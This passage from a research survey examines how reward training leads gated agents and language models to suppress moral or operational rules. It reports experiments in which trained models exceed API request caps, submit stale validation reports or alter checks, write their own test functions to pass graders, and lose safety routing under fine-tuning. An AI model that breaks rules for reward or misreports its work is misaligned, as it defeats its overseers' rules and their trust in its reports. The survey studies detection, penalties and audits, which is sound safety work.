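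The attention and precision routers are a closer parallel to rule suppression than the usual collapse is. The attention router comes to skip attention because that uses less compute, just as the gate moves to the learned module because crossing the playground earns more reward. Skipping attention also doesn't improve with practice, since it always contributes nothing. But the routers choose the option that uses less compute for nearly every token, including those for which full attention would have been worth the extra compute. These routers end up doing worse even on their own training objective, whereas a gate that suppresses a rule raises its training reward.

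The evidence for this chain is weak. Balashov and Ponomarova call their collapse curves "illustrative of the qualitative dynamics", and say their reported numbers illustrate the trends the design aims for. In those numbers, a 410-million-parameter model has a perplexity of 11.7 with all their safeguards, and 12.5 or 12.6 when they remove either of the two meant to stop the chain.

One of those safeguards penalises a router when the entropy of its average use drops below half of the maximum. Unlike *BlendRL*'s entropy bonus, which acted on the gate weight itself, this penalty applies only to the average. With two modules, the average weight must stay between about 0.11 and 0.89 to avoid it. If 90% of states are harmless, a gate at 0.9 in those states and 0 in binding ones averages 0.81 and would not be penalised.

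Routers that choose between whole language models face a similar problem. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes collapse to a single cheap model as a common concern for routers that take cost into account. In its best configuration, the paper's router spread requests over ten models, and the most used model handled about 32% of them. When the developers removed all information about the individual request, the router sent every request to that model. This matches the earlier condition on the gate's inputs.

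*When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers that choose the expensive model too often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do about as well. In its analysis, variation between requests makes the choice unstable, but only a lasting difference between the models' average scores pushes it consistently in one direction. Rule suppression also needs a consistent difference, in this case in reward. Random noise in the reward would make the gate weight wander, while a rule that lowers the reward by 4 points whenever it binds, as in the worked example, pushes the weight down every time.

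### Routing in safety-trained language models

In a mixture-of-experts language model trained to refuse harmful requests, the router might help produce the refusals. Three recent studies examine this. None of them trains a router with a reward for breaking a rule, and their models have no separate rule module. They can show whether later training disturbs the link between a router and safe behaviour, but they can't show that such a reward would teach the router to avoid the rule.

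In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) built on earlier findings that refusals depend heavily on certain experts. They measured how much fine-tuning shifted the routing of harmful requests away from that of the original, safety-trained model. In three models, the routing drifted even when the new training data was harmless, and the models gave more unsafe answers. The drift was larger when the data included harmful material. Drift and unsafe answers were strongly correlated across training.

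Two quantities that both grow during training will tend to be correlated, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the drift caused the unsafe answers. SafeMoE, the defence Kim and colleagues propose, provides better evidence. It adds a penalty for moving the routing of harmful requests away from the original routing. In one model trained on data that included harmful examples, 62% of answers were unsafe without the penalty and 5% with it. The model's score on its new task, summarising dialogues, barely changed (49.3 against 48.9). Preventing the drift thus prevented most of the unsafe answers, although the penalty may also have changed other parts of the model.

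The router probably drifts under harmless data because it uses the same parameters for all inputs, so learning one task also changes how it treats others. This drift is not rule suppression, because ordinary instructions and answers don't reward the model for complying with a harmful request and so don't conflict with the rule. The earlier analysis of the gate predicted a similar side effect, in which lowering the weight at one playground also lowers it at a school yard. Kim and colleagues add that training can move the router even without a conflict with the rule.

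Safety training can rely on the router too. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary safety training makes a model look safer by steering harmful requests away from the experts that produce unsafe answers, without fixing those experts. They trained both the router and the experts of a model on safe refusals. The model's rate of harmless answers to three kinds of adversarial request rose from 0.10–0.47 to 0.99–1.00.

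Liang and colleagues then made the trained model process the same requests with its original routing, and the rate fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. This means that about half to three quarters of the improvement depended on the new routing, with the share varying by the kind of request. The rest remained with the original routing, so the training had also partly repaired the experts.

The alternative method, RASA, retrains the experts most involved in unsafe answers while holding the routing fixed, and adjusts the router in a separate phase. The same test lowered RASA's rate by only 0.04 to 0.06. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, which restores the original routing. RASA changes the routing much less, so the test disturbs it less. In the ordinary model, the test may send experts inputs they are no longer tuned to handle.

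The training objective here was safety, so the router shifted towards the safer experts. A gate trained on task reward in a binding state would shift away from the moral rule. In both cases, training can meet its objective by changing which module handles an input, without changing what the modules would do. A rise in the gate weight during safety training could therefore be fragile, because later training on another objective might send the inputs back to a learned module that is as likely to break the rule as before.

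Liang and colleagues also tested SafeMoE's approach of keeping the routing close to its original state. In their smallest model, this only slightly raised the rate of harmless answers, for example from 0.10 to 0.18 on one kind of request. The original model already answered many of these requests unsafely, so preserving its routing could not help much. For the same reason, freezing a gate over moral rules fails if the gate has already learned to switch them off.

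Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET* that routing depends far more on a request's topic than on whether the request is harmful or the model refuses it. They also found that safety behaviour can change while the routing stays almost the same. This suggests that much of what produces a refusal lies inside the experts that handle the topic.

This conflicts with the idea that a router switches between safe and unsafe experts, but not with Kim and colleagues' measurements. A router reads the output of earlier layers, so training that changes those layers also changes the routing. Some of the routing drift may therefore accompany a loss of safety without causing it. The restored-routing test suggests that another part of the drift does contribute to the loss, at least in a model whose safety training changed the router.

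The result of Zhang and colleagues is a reason not to treat the weight of a gate over explicit rules as a measure of compliance. The delivery robot's gate was frozen at 1, but training still narrowed the robot's concept of "near", so an inspector who checked only the gate would have found nothing wrong.

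## Is dropping the rule a form of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats what the designers wanted. A gate that drops a moral rule in binding states earns more reward, so whether it is hacking depends on what its designers wanted.

Dropping the rule is reward hacking if the delivery company wanted fast deliveries within the rules but trained the gate on speed alone, perhaps because speed is easy to measure. The gate then earned more reward by switching off a rule the company wanted followed.

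On the other reading, the reward measured the work correctly. The parcel arrived in 4 minutes instead of 7, and the robot didn't tamper with the clock or game the reward in any other way. The company had left the rule out of the objective.

The two interpretations call for different repairs. The company can replace a faulty measurement. But if the measurement is already correct, a more accurate clock would still show that the playground route is faster, so the company has to change the objective or limit what the robot can do.

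Researchers' definitions do not settle whether dropping the rule is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for meeting the literal objective but not its intent, and "reward hacking" for the related case of exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation. The robot's short cut fits "specification gaming" better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts exploiting omissions as reward hacking if the intended outcome doesn't improve. By that definition, the short cut is reward hacking if the intended outcome was a delivery within the rules, but not if it was a fast delivery.

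### A formal test

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

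For the robot, let $J_1$ be the task reward and $J_2$ what the company values, which is the task reward minus $h$ points of harm for each crossing. The road is worth 13 points under both. Crossing is worth 16 under $J_1$ and $16-h$ under $J_2$. If $h$ is 10, the two rank the routes in opposite orders, so they are hackable. If $h$ is 0, they are equal for every policy, so no hacking is possible.

The second reading therefore rules out hacking only if speed is all the company values. If the company thinks a crossing does more than 3 points of harm, the pair is hackable even though the clock is accurate, because the definition treats a reward that leaves something out the same as one that measures something badly.

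Skalse and colleagues illustrate omission with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it counts two rooms and omits the third, it never reverses the owner's ranking. In this example, omission is safe as long as all the omitted things together are worth no more than any single thing the reward counts. A reward that counted a few saved minutes but omitted a rule protecting children would fail this test, because the rule is worth more than the minutes.

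Even a small harm makes a reward hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose a crossing does 2 points of harm, so the company still gains 1 point more from it than from the road. At a second address, a legal short cut saves 1 minute and does no harm. The table compares two policies by their gains over a robot that uses neither short cut.

| Policy | Gain in task reward | Gain in value to the company |
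|---|---|---|
| Cross the playground on half the trips, never use the legal short cut | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Never cross the playground, always use the legal short cut | 1 | 1 |

The first policy scores higher on task reward, and the second scores higher on the company's values. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small change in the probabilities of actions, any two non-constant reward functions either rank all policies identically or are hackable.

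The result changes if the robot must do the same thing on every trip to a given address. It then has four policies, with task gains of 0, 1, 3 and 4 and true gains of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the two rankings never reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the general result for finite sets of policies. In that version, there is always an unhackable reward function that ranks the policies differently, unless the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. But that function need not be minutes saved, so the result gives the company little assurance.

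Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability is a property of two reward functions, and training may never reach the policies that they rank differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a misspecified reward, which orders outcomes wrongly, and hacking, in which optimisation shifts behaviour towards outcomes that score well but are worse. A gate's task reward is misspecified before training starts, and the hacking is the fall in the gate weight during training.

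*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as saying that a training reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

The reference here is the starting gate from the earlier worked example, which is set at 0.9 and can gain 10 points by breaking the rule or 6 by obeying it. If breaking the rule does harm $h$, the reference gate is worth $6.4 - 0.1h$ in binding states and the fully trained gate is worth $10 - h$. The trained gate is worse exactly when $h$ exceeds 4, the reward given up by obeying. If the harm is less than 4, dropping the rule is not reward hacking under this definition. The exception may be justified, but training would have led the gate to drop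 the rule even if the harm had been 400.

### Tasks in which breaking the rule pays

The closest evidence from language models comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026). Shen trained a model on simulated office and software jobs. The instructions stated each job's rules during both training and testing, but the task reward did not count violations.

Each conflict task had to meet two conditions. The first is that the model can complete the job without breaking a rule. The second is that some violation earns more than every compliant strategy. If $\tau$ is a whole run of the task, $V(\tau)$ its task reward above a fixed baseline and $C$ the set of compliant runs, the second condition is

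$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) \;<\; \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau)$$

This defines a binding state over whole runs instead of single decisions. The left side is the most reward an obedient agent can earn, and the shortfall is the reward it gives up by obeying. In one task, the model completes computing jobs using its own resources and requests to an outside service (an API), and the work order caps the total number of requests. Whether a request breaks the rule depends on how many came before it, and spreading requests over several accounts doesn't raise the cap.

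The first condition matters because it makes every violation avoidable. Otherwise, the model might break a rule only to avoid failing at the job.

Shen could not try every possible run, so he calculated an upper bound on what any compliant run could earn. He then carried out a rule-breaking run with the same tools the model would have and checked that it earned more than the bound. A model's own run counts as a *certified profitable violation* if it breaks a rule and earns more than the best compliant reward or a valid upper bound on it. This definition excludes accidents and clumsy violations that gain nothing.

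Two of the tasks match the two readings. In the API task, the reward counts real output, and extra requests produce more of it. In the Validation task, the model repairs a faulty product and publishes a report that the product passes its checks. The reward depends on the report, and the model can submit an old one or change the checks.

### How a policy can drop a rule without a gate

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, using GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

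Suppose that seven of eight attempts follow the rule and each earn a reward of 0.7, while the eighth breaks it and earns 0.9. The average is 0.725, so the violation scores 0.175 above average and each compliant attempt scores 0.025 below. The update therefore makes the violation more likely, even though nobody told the model to break the rule and the model has no gate to adjust.

As with the gate, the expected push towards the violation is proportional to the reward gap between violating and complying. But many versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which cancels out the size of the gap. In the example, the violating run gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward was 0.2 or 0.002 higher than the others', as long as nothing else made the rewards differ. A small gain made the gate weight fall more slowly, but with this scaling even a slight gain from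 breaking a rule can push the policy strongly towards breaking it.

The model still has to try the violation before training can reinforce it. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that a group of attempts that all earn the same reward produces no update. On the API task with a request cap, 12.5% of the untrained model's attempts were profitable violations. If every task had that rate, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one profitable violation.

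### What Shen's models learned

Shen compared the untrained model with one trained on task reward and one trained on task reward minus a penalty of 1 for any run that broke a rule. The table gives results for 48 attempts by each model at capped API tasks.

| | Untrained | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Certified profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
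| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work (average score) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so the second model did not need its violations to reach it. The violations produced real extra output. This was not reward hacking if the designers wanted only output, because the reward measured exactly that. If they wanted output within the cap, however, the rise from 0.675 to 0.908 came largely from hacking.

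On Validation, both readings lead to the same verdict because the model was both breaking the rules and failing at the job. Profitable violations rose from 1 attempt in 48 to all 48. The reported score came close to its maximum, but the real work score under the rules was only 0.072 after training on task reward, compared with 0.808 after training with the penalty.

Training also produced violations on tasks where Shen had seen none before. On nine API tasks, the untrained model broke no rules in 36 attempts, while the model trained on task reward broke at least one in 32 of 36. Shen chose these tasks because the untrained model had no recorded violations on them, so its true violation rate was probably a little above zero. That could explain only a small part of the rise.

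Real training data would mix such conflicts with ordinary tasks. Shen therefore trained two models for the same length of time, one with conflicts in 25% of its tasks and the other with conflicts in all of them. The first made profitable violations in 18.8% of capped API attempts and the second in 81.3%.

The advantage disappeared with longer training. After 128 updates on the 25% mixture, the model made profitable violations in 97.9% of API attempts (47 of 48) and 83.3% of attempts on a second resource task. On API tasks that permitted the extra requests, it had a perfect work score of 1.000, so a test on those tasks alone would have missed the problem. In the gate's worked example, rarer conflicts also delayed the loss of the rule but didn't prevent it.

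Training on task reward did not make the model disregard rules in general, and violations spread unevenly to tasks it had not trained on. In one test, a model trained on other reporting tasks had to repair components and publish their check results. Its violations rose only from 0 to 2 in 24 attempts, and neither was profitable. In a release task with changing permissions, the untrained model finished without a violation in 27 of 64 attempts, and the model trained on task reward did so in 29. In a similar task with changing evidence rules, the number of attempts finished without a violation fell from 43 to 34.

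This resembles a gate with fairly sharp inputs, which loses a rule mainly where breaking it increased reward. But these models have no explicit gate or separate rule module. The rules are text in the instructions, and training changes the whole policy. The results show how the same incentive changes behaviour, but they can't show that a weight on the rule fell. Shen tested only the 4B model, so it is unknown whether larger models would change as much.

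### How large the penalty must be

The penalty's threshold follows from the second condition. Let $V_c^*$ be the most that a compliant run can earn and $V_s^*$ the most that a violating run can earn. A penalty of $\lambda$ on every run that breaks a rule leaves the first number unchanged and reduces the second to $V_s^* - \lambda$. The best compliant run comes out ahead exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

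The delivery robot's threshold is the 3 points it gains by crossing, although the Pac-Man gate's tipping point was well above the immediate gain from eating a ghost.

In one of Shen's billing tasks, the best compliant run earned 0.87 and a violating run earned 0.91. The threshold is therefore at least 0.04, far below the penalty of 1 that Shen used in training.

Shen's penalty applies once per run, however many violations the run contains. If the robot passes five playgrounds on one round and saves 3 points by crossing each one, a penalty for every crossing only has to exceed 3 points to deter it. A penalty applied once per round has to exceed 15, because crossing the other four playgrounds adds nothing to the penalty for the first. A robot that crosses one playground by accident would also have no reason to avoid the rest of them on that round.

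The penalty needed to deter a crossing rises with the value of the task. If a delivery of urgent medicine makes every saved minute worth ten times as much, the gap at the playground grows from 3 points to 30, and a penalty of 10 is no longer enough. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this result for an agent that gives fixed weights to its task and to a rule of conduct. If the task has any positive weight, raising its value eventually brings the probability of breaking the rule close to 1, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

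Even a large enough penalty does not guarantee that training will find the compliant policy. Shen continued training a model that had already learned to violate the rules. With task reward alone, it broke a rule in 44 of 48 capped API attempts, compared with 34 when the penalty was added. The penalty made the best compliant run worth more than the best violation, but the model had not yet moved to the compliant policy. Similarly, a gate weight near 0 recovers slowly after the designers correct the reward.

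The same model from Brennan and colleagues shows how later training on the task alone can undo compliance. Their learner counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and chooses in those proportions. Suppose it has seen 100 cases in which following the rule was right, and then enters a training environment that always rewards the task. If we ignore its starting assumptions, it breaks the rule 20% of the time after 25 of the new cases and half the time after 100. If it had first seen 200 cases of following the rule, it would need 200 new cases to reach half. Longer moral training delays the reversal in proportion, but violations become common well before the learner mainly breaks the rule. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks and only propose an experiment with language models.

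### Evidence from other reward-trained models

Shen created the conflicts deliberately. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for similar effects in models that companies had trained for general use. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All four models exploited the tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

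The rise was much larger in coding settings (301% on average) than in others (43%), perhaps because much of the training had used coding tasks. Some of the rise reflects greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes got too little done to exploit anything. Outsiders also don't know whether exploits earned reward during the companies' training, so the comparison can't show that rewarding violations caused the change.

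Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also gave the models an explicit rule against using the exploit available in each setting, such as writing code that merely reproduces the expected test answers. The rule reduced exploits in every model except one that rarely used them anyway. It almost eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on the coding tasks.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader accepted if it ran without an error. By the end of training, the model cheated in 49.8% of attempts. Adding a term to the training objective cut this to almost zero, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such failures as a structural consequence of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models. The experiment only partly fits that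 description, because the cheating almost disappeared even though the flawed task reward was unchanged.

The derivation for the gate predicts that training won't weaken a rule if obeying it doesn't reduce reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers a small test of this. Researchers trained models to follow assigned rules, including a preference for certain cheeses, and then rewarded them for hacking. A preference for cheese has no obvious effect on whether a hack earns reward. With one version of the rule training, the model still chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions after the reward training. With another version, the figure fell to 46.4%, so training on reward can also damage a rule even when obeying it doesn't reduce reward.

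### Violations that reward does not explain

Li and Shi trained agents on rules they call outcome-neutral, because keeping them does not decide whether the task succeeds. Examples are reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on success broke such rules in nearly every episode. In a test with real computer commands, they averaged 3.71 violations per episode, against 0.66 for agents trained with an added penalty. The two groups succeeded about equally often (12.2% and 9.7%).

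If the agent can succeed just as well by keeping the rules, the rules do not bind in these states, so the violations are not rule suppression. They are not clearly reward hacking either, because they may not have increased the agent's reward. Training that rewards only success gives the agent no reason to stop a bad habit. Li and Shi also say that violations often raise apparent success in real deployments. In those cases, the rules would bind.

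Some models break a stated rule even when the experiment doesn't train them on task reward. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told models never to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger sum into smaller transfers. When Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never advised breaking the limit. When it had a tool for making transfers, it broke or tried to break the limit in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 12% of scenarios that described an emergency. If the model had been weighing the rule against the benefit of the transfer, the emergency should have led to more violations.

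A high violation rate is therefore weak evidence that training on reward caused a model to ignore a rule. Shen's evidence is stronger because he measured the same model before and after training and checked that breaking the rule increased the reward.

Agents can also break a rule they have just read, even when they gain nothing by doing so. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange care on behalf of simulated patients and must get consent for certain actions. In 29% of the runs where an agent read the consent instructions, it still took an action without the required permission. Runs with violations took 6 more steps on average than valid runs by the same model on the same case, so breaking the rules did not save effort.

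## How can a justified exception be told from a suppressed rule?

Some rules deserve exceptions, so a gate that stops applying a rule may be working as its designers intended. A well-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) points out that the rule did not anticipate an ambulance coming for an injured person, and argues that the ambulance should drive in. The paper also mentions Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A rescue robot that took this law literally might stop a bystander from cutting into a victim's windpipe to help them breathe.

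The playground rule is just as crude. If a child collapses on the far side of the playground while the robot is carrying the medicine the child needs, a gate weight fixed at 1 still makes the robot take the road and arrive three minutes later. Nobody can list every such case in advance, and a trained gate seems to offer a way to learn the unlisted ones from experience.

A rule can also be wrong from the start. BiPaRS learned to invert a harmful hint. Hu and colleagues built it because people who turn their knowledge into rewards introduce cognitive bias and may not be experts in the task. People who write moral penalties have the same weaknesses. On this view, a falling weight in binding states is a correction, and calling it suppression assumes that the rule was right.

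The objection is correct that moral rules have justified exceptions, but task reward does not contain the information a gate would need to find them.

### Two rules that cost the same

Suppose that two rules each bind in 10% of episodes and that obeying either one loses 4 points, as in the worked example. One forbids a path across a playground that the city removed last year, so it protects nobody. The other forbids a path across a playground full of children. Dropping the first rule is an improvement and dropping the second is dangerous, but both weights get the same gradient, so if they start at the same value, they fall at the same rate. A camera that shows the children lets the gate store a separate weight for each place, but task reward still pushes both weights down.

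More generally, let $e(s)$ be 1 if an exception is justified in state $s$ and 0 if it isn't. The gradient contains the visit frequency, the current weight and the two task values, but not $e(s)$. If we reverse every value of $e$ but keep the states, the modules' proposals and the rewards the same, training will therefore produce the same gate. Any exceptions it made that were justified before the reversal are unjustified after it. In statistical terms, $e$ is not identified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine it.

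The gate's weight falls whenever the loss is above zero, whether it is 0.04 points or 40, so the gate doesn't use the size of the loss to separate justified exceptions from suppressed rules. Larger losses may more often indicate justified exceptions, since keeping an ambulance out of a park causes a far larger loss than delaying a parcel. But to use the loss as evidence, a designer would have to choose a threshold, and choosing it well requires cases in which somebody already knows whether the exception was justified. A threshold would also exempt any parcel whose owner paid enough for fast delivery.

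Some justified exceptions bring no task reward. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that carries a package across a narrow bridge. It has a duty to wait while someone is on the bridge, because it would otherwise push them into the water, and a duty to pull out anyone who is drowning. The duties conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning. Baum and colleagues assume that rescue takes priority, so the robot may set aside its duty to wait.

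A gate trained on fast deliveries would also drop the duty to wait, because waiting delays the package. In the hard case, it would send the robot onto the bridge, as the exception requires, but the robot would then drive on to the southern shore and leave both people in the water. When nobody was drowning, the robot would still push the person off the bridge. An observer who saw only the robot's first move in the hard case could mistake the suppressed rule for a justified exception.

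### A judge who names the reason

Baum and colleagues propose that the robot learn its priorities from a moral judge, a person or program that reviews its actions. Suppose the robot already has both duties but no ranking between them. When they conflict, it picks one at random, and a filter removes every move incompatible with that duty. If it waits, the judge tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The robot then ranks the rescue rule above the rule it acted on, and follows the rescue rule whenever the two conflict again. If the robot had no rescue rule, it would add one before ranking the two.

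The judge tells the robot that it should have set one duty aside and which fact justified doing so, neither of which task reward provides. Task reward doesn't affect the ranking, so a slow rescue has the same priority as a quick one. But the judge comments only on mistakes, so if the robot happens to pick the rescue, it learns nothing and chooses at random again next time.

Two judges might also rank rescue and waiting in opposite orders, which would leave the robot with each rule ranked above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. Their ranking also gives the same answer for one person and for five if the only fact it uses is that someone is on the bridge.

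Baum and colleagues reported no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* presented the first implementation, and its agent learned its duties from feedback in initial tests. The judge giving that feedback was a program with hand-written rules, so the tests show that an agent can learn a known ranking from feedback, but not that people would give consistent feedback.

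A language model can also act as the judge. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated societies of agents, uses one prompt to score how much an agent would benefit from breaking a rule, counting time pressure and convenience as well as threats to safety. According to the prompt, this score "does not by itself license violation". A separate prompt is used to judge whether the situation justifies the violation, which must meet three criteria, including that it is the minimum action needed. In one example, running a red light gets a legitimacy score of 92 out of 100 because there is a severe fire nearby. If the language model keeps the two judgments separate, the delivery robot's three saved minutes would raise only the benefit score.

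### Credences in moral theories

A designer may be unsure which moral theory should decide the exceptions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an agent several theories and a credence in each, meaning a degree of belief. The credences add up to 1. The designers set them from their own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, and training doesn't change them. The simplest way to combine the theories is

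$$R(s,a) = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a)$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i$ is its score for an action. The weights are the same in every state, but the agent can still make exceptions, because the scores depend on what is at stake.

Ecoffet and Lehman test this on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the agent can switch it to a track where it will hit one person. Under utilitarianism, which here counts the people harmed, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores $-X$. Under deontology, which judges actions by rules, switching scores −1 because the agent would cause the harm, and doing nothing scores 0.

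If $X$ is 5 and each theory has a credence of 0.5, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent switches. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 changes none of its preferences, but switching then scores −5.5 and doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent does nothing. Neither scale is correct, because one theory's scores count people and the other's measure how far the agent caused the harm. The earlier blend of points and clean trips had the same problem.

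Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use *variance voting*, in which the program subtracts each theory's average score over the available actions and divides by the typical spread of its scores. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their spread by 10, so the scale cancels out. The stakes still matter because the program averages the spread over many situations. Suppose each episode is a single decision and $X$ varies evenly between 1 and 10. Under this formula, the agent switches to save five people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 57%, and to save ten if it is above 37%.

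Variance voting has a different flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. An agent following either theory would never choose it, but it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that their difference for the other two actions hardly counts. In the single-decision calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch to save five people rises from 57% to 89%. In the experiments, the agent also did nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. A designer could change when a robot breaks a rule by adding a catastrophic action that the robot will never take.

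*Nash voting* gives each theory an equal budget of votes and trains the theories to spend it against each other. The doomsday action did not affect it, but in the basic trolley problem the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that every method involves a trade-off because, under voting theory, no voting system can have all the desirable properties. They ran each variant only once, in very small simulated worlds.

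*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank moral theories instead of putting them on a common scale. In its example, one theory favours stealing insulin and another favours waiting. If the theory that favours waiting ranks higher, the agent waits, however much good the theft would do. If the two rank equally, the ranking doesn't settle the choice and the designer needs another method.

Szabo and Modgil adjust the credence in each moral theory according to how reliable that theory is in the situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a room of insulin in a country under blockade. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot can't predict well. The designer therefore multiplies the utilitarian credence for that room, 0.6, by a reliability factor of 0.1, and leaves the rule-based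 theory at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the credences become 0.13 for the utilitarian theory and 0.87 for the rule-based one.

By contrast, an unforeseen situation lowers the credence in rule-based theories, and so would let the ambulance into the park. A weight can therefore depend on the state without depending on reward.

The method can overrule every theory at once. In a second version of the example, both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient, but the robot saves the patient because that option has a combined score of 2.61, against 2.2 for saving the insulin. Szabo and Modgil consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

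Szabo and Modgil also prove that suitable factors can turn any starting credences into any others, which poses a more serious risk. They choose the factors by hand, but if a designer trained them on task reward, the factors could push the credence in a rule towards 0, just as a gate does. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that future work let agents revise their own credences from experience. If that experience consisted of task reward, the same would happen.

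### Tests an auditor could run

An auditor who can read a finished gate's weight in any state should check the binding states separately, because the average weight can be as high as 0.82 after training has nearly eliminated the rule. A weight of 0.9 in harmless states and 0.1 in binding ones shows that the gate drops the rule where it conflicts with reward. But the gate would have these weights whether the playground had been removed or was busy, so they don't show whether the exceptions are justified.

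The binding states may also be hard to find. They aren't labeled in the logs, so the auditor has to estimate how much reward each action would have earned, and will miss a shortcut that the robot never tried. If the rule binds in one state in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of containing no binding states.

The auditor can also plot the weight against $\Delta(s)$, the reward lost by obeying the rule. Suppose three states each occur in 10% of episodes, and obeying the rule in them loses 1, 4 and 8 points respectively. If all three weights start at 0.9, they are about 0.87, 0.50 and 0.10 after 33 updates. A downward slope suggests that the gate suppresses the rule more when obeying it loses more reward. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes the corresponding theory from economics, in which people comply when the expected penalty for a violation exceeds its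 expected benefit.

The slope disappears after long training, when the weight is close to 0 wherever obeying the rule reduces reward. The plot therefore has to include states where obeying doesn't reduce it. Otherwise the plot shows a flat line near zero, and the auditor can't tell whether training on reward lowered the weight or the designers set it low everywhere.

The slope of the gate's weight against lost task reward can also mislead. If emergencies are justified exceptions and following the rule in them loses a lot of reward, a gate that had learned only the justified exceptions would also have lower weights where more reward is lost.

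The auditor can separate the two explanations by building pairs of cases. In the first kind of pair, only the justification changes. Suppose the rule module always forbids crossing the playground. In one case children are playing there, and in the other the city has closed and emptied it for repairs. In both cases, crossing earns 16 points and taking the road earns 13. In the second kind of pair, only the reward changes. Children are present in both cases, but crossing saves 1 minute in one and 6 minutes in the other.

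| Weight when only the justification changes | Weight when only the reward changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower if the exception is justified | Same | The gate has learned the exception |
| Same | Lower if obeying costs more | Training is suppressing the rule |
| Lower if the exception is justified | Lower if obeying costs more | The gate has learned the exception, but a large enough reward also overrides the rule |
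| High in both cases | High in both cases | The gate applies the rule without exceptions |
| Low in both cases | Low in both cases | Suppression is complete, or the gate never gave the rule much weight |

The weight is misleading if the rule module already includes the exception. When the playground is closed, such a module permits crossing, so both modules give the same output and training leaves the weight at 0.9. When children are present, the rule module forbids crossing and training lowers the weight. The gate then appears to respond to the justification, but in the wrong direction, and the robot crosses in both cases. The auditor should therefore record the robot's actions as well as the weight.

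Comparing actions also works for language-model agents, which usually have no such gate to read. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) contains 188 pairs of office tasks, with each pair sharing an objective but differing in permissions. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse if the notice is already in force and approve if it takes effect later. In Shen's paired tasks, the model trained with a penalty made 9 outside requests under a cap and 17 when the instructions allowed more.

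Each pair should differ in only one relevant fact. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, the user's message was identical in 115 of the 155 pairs for which the paper reports this. In the other 40, an agent might decide differently because of the wording.

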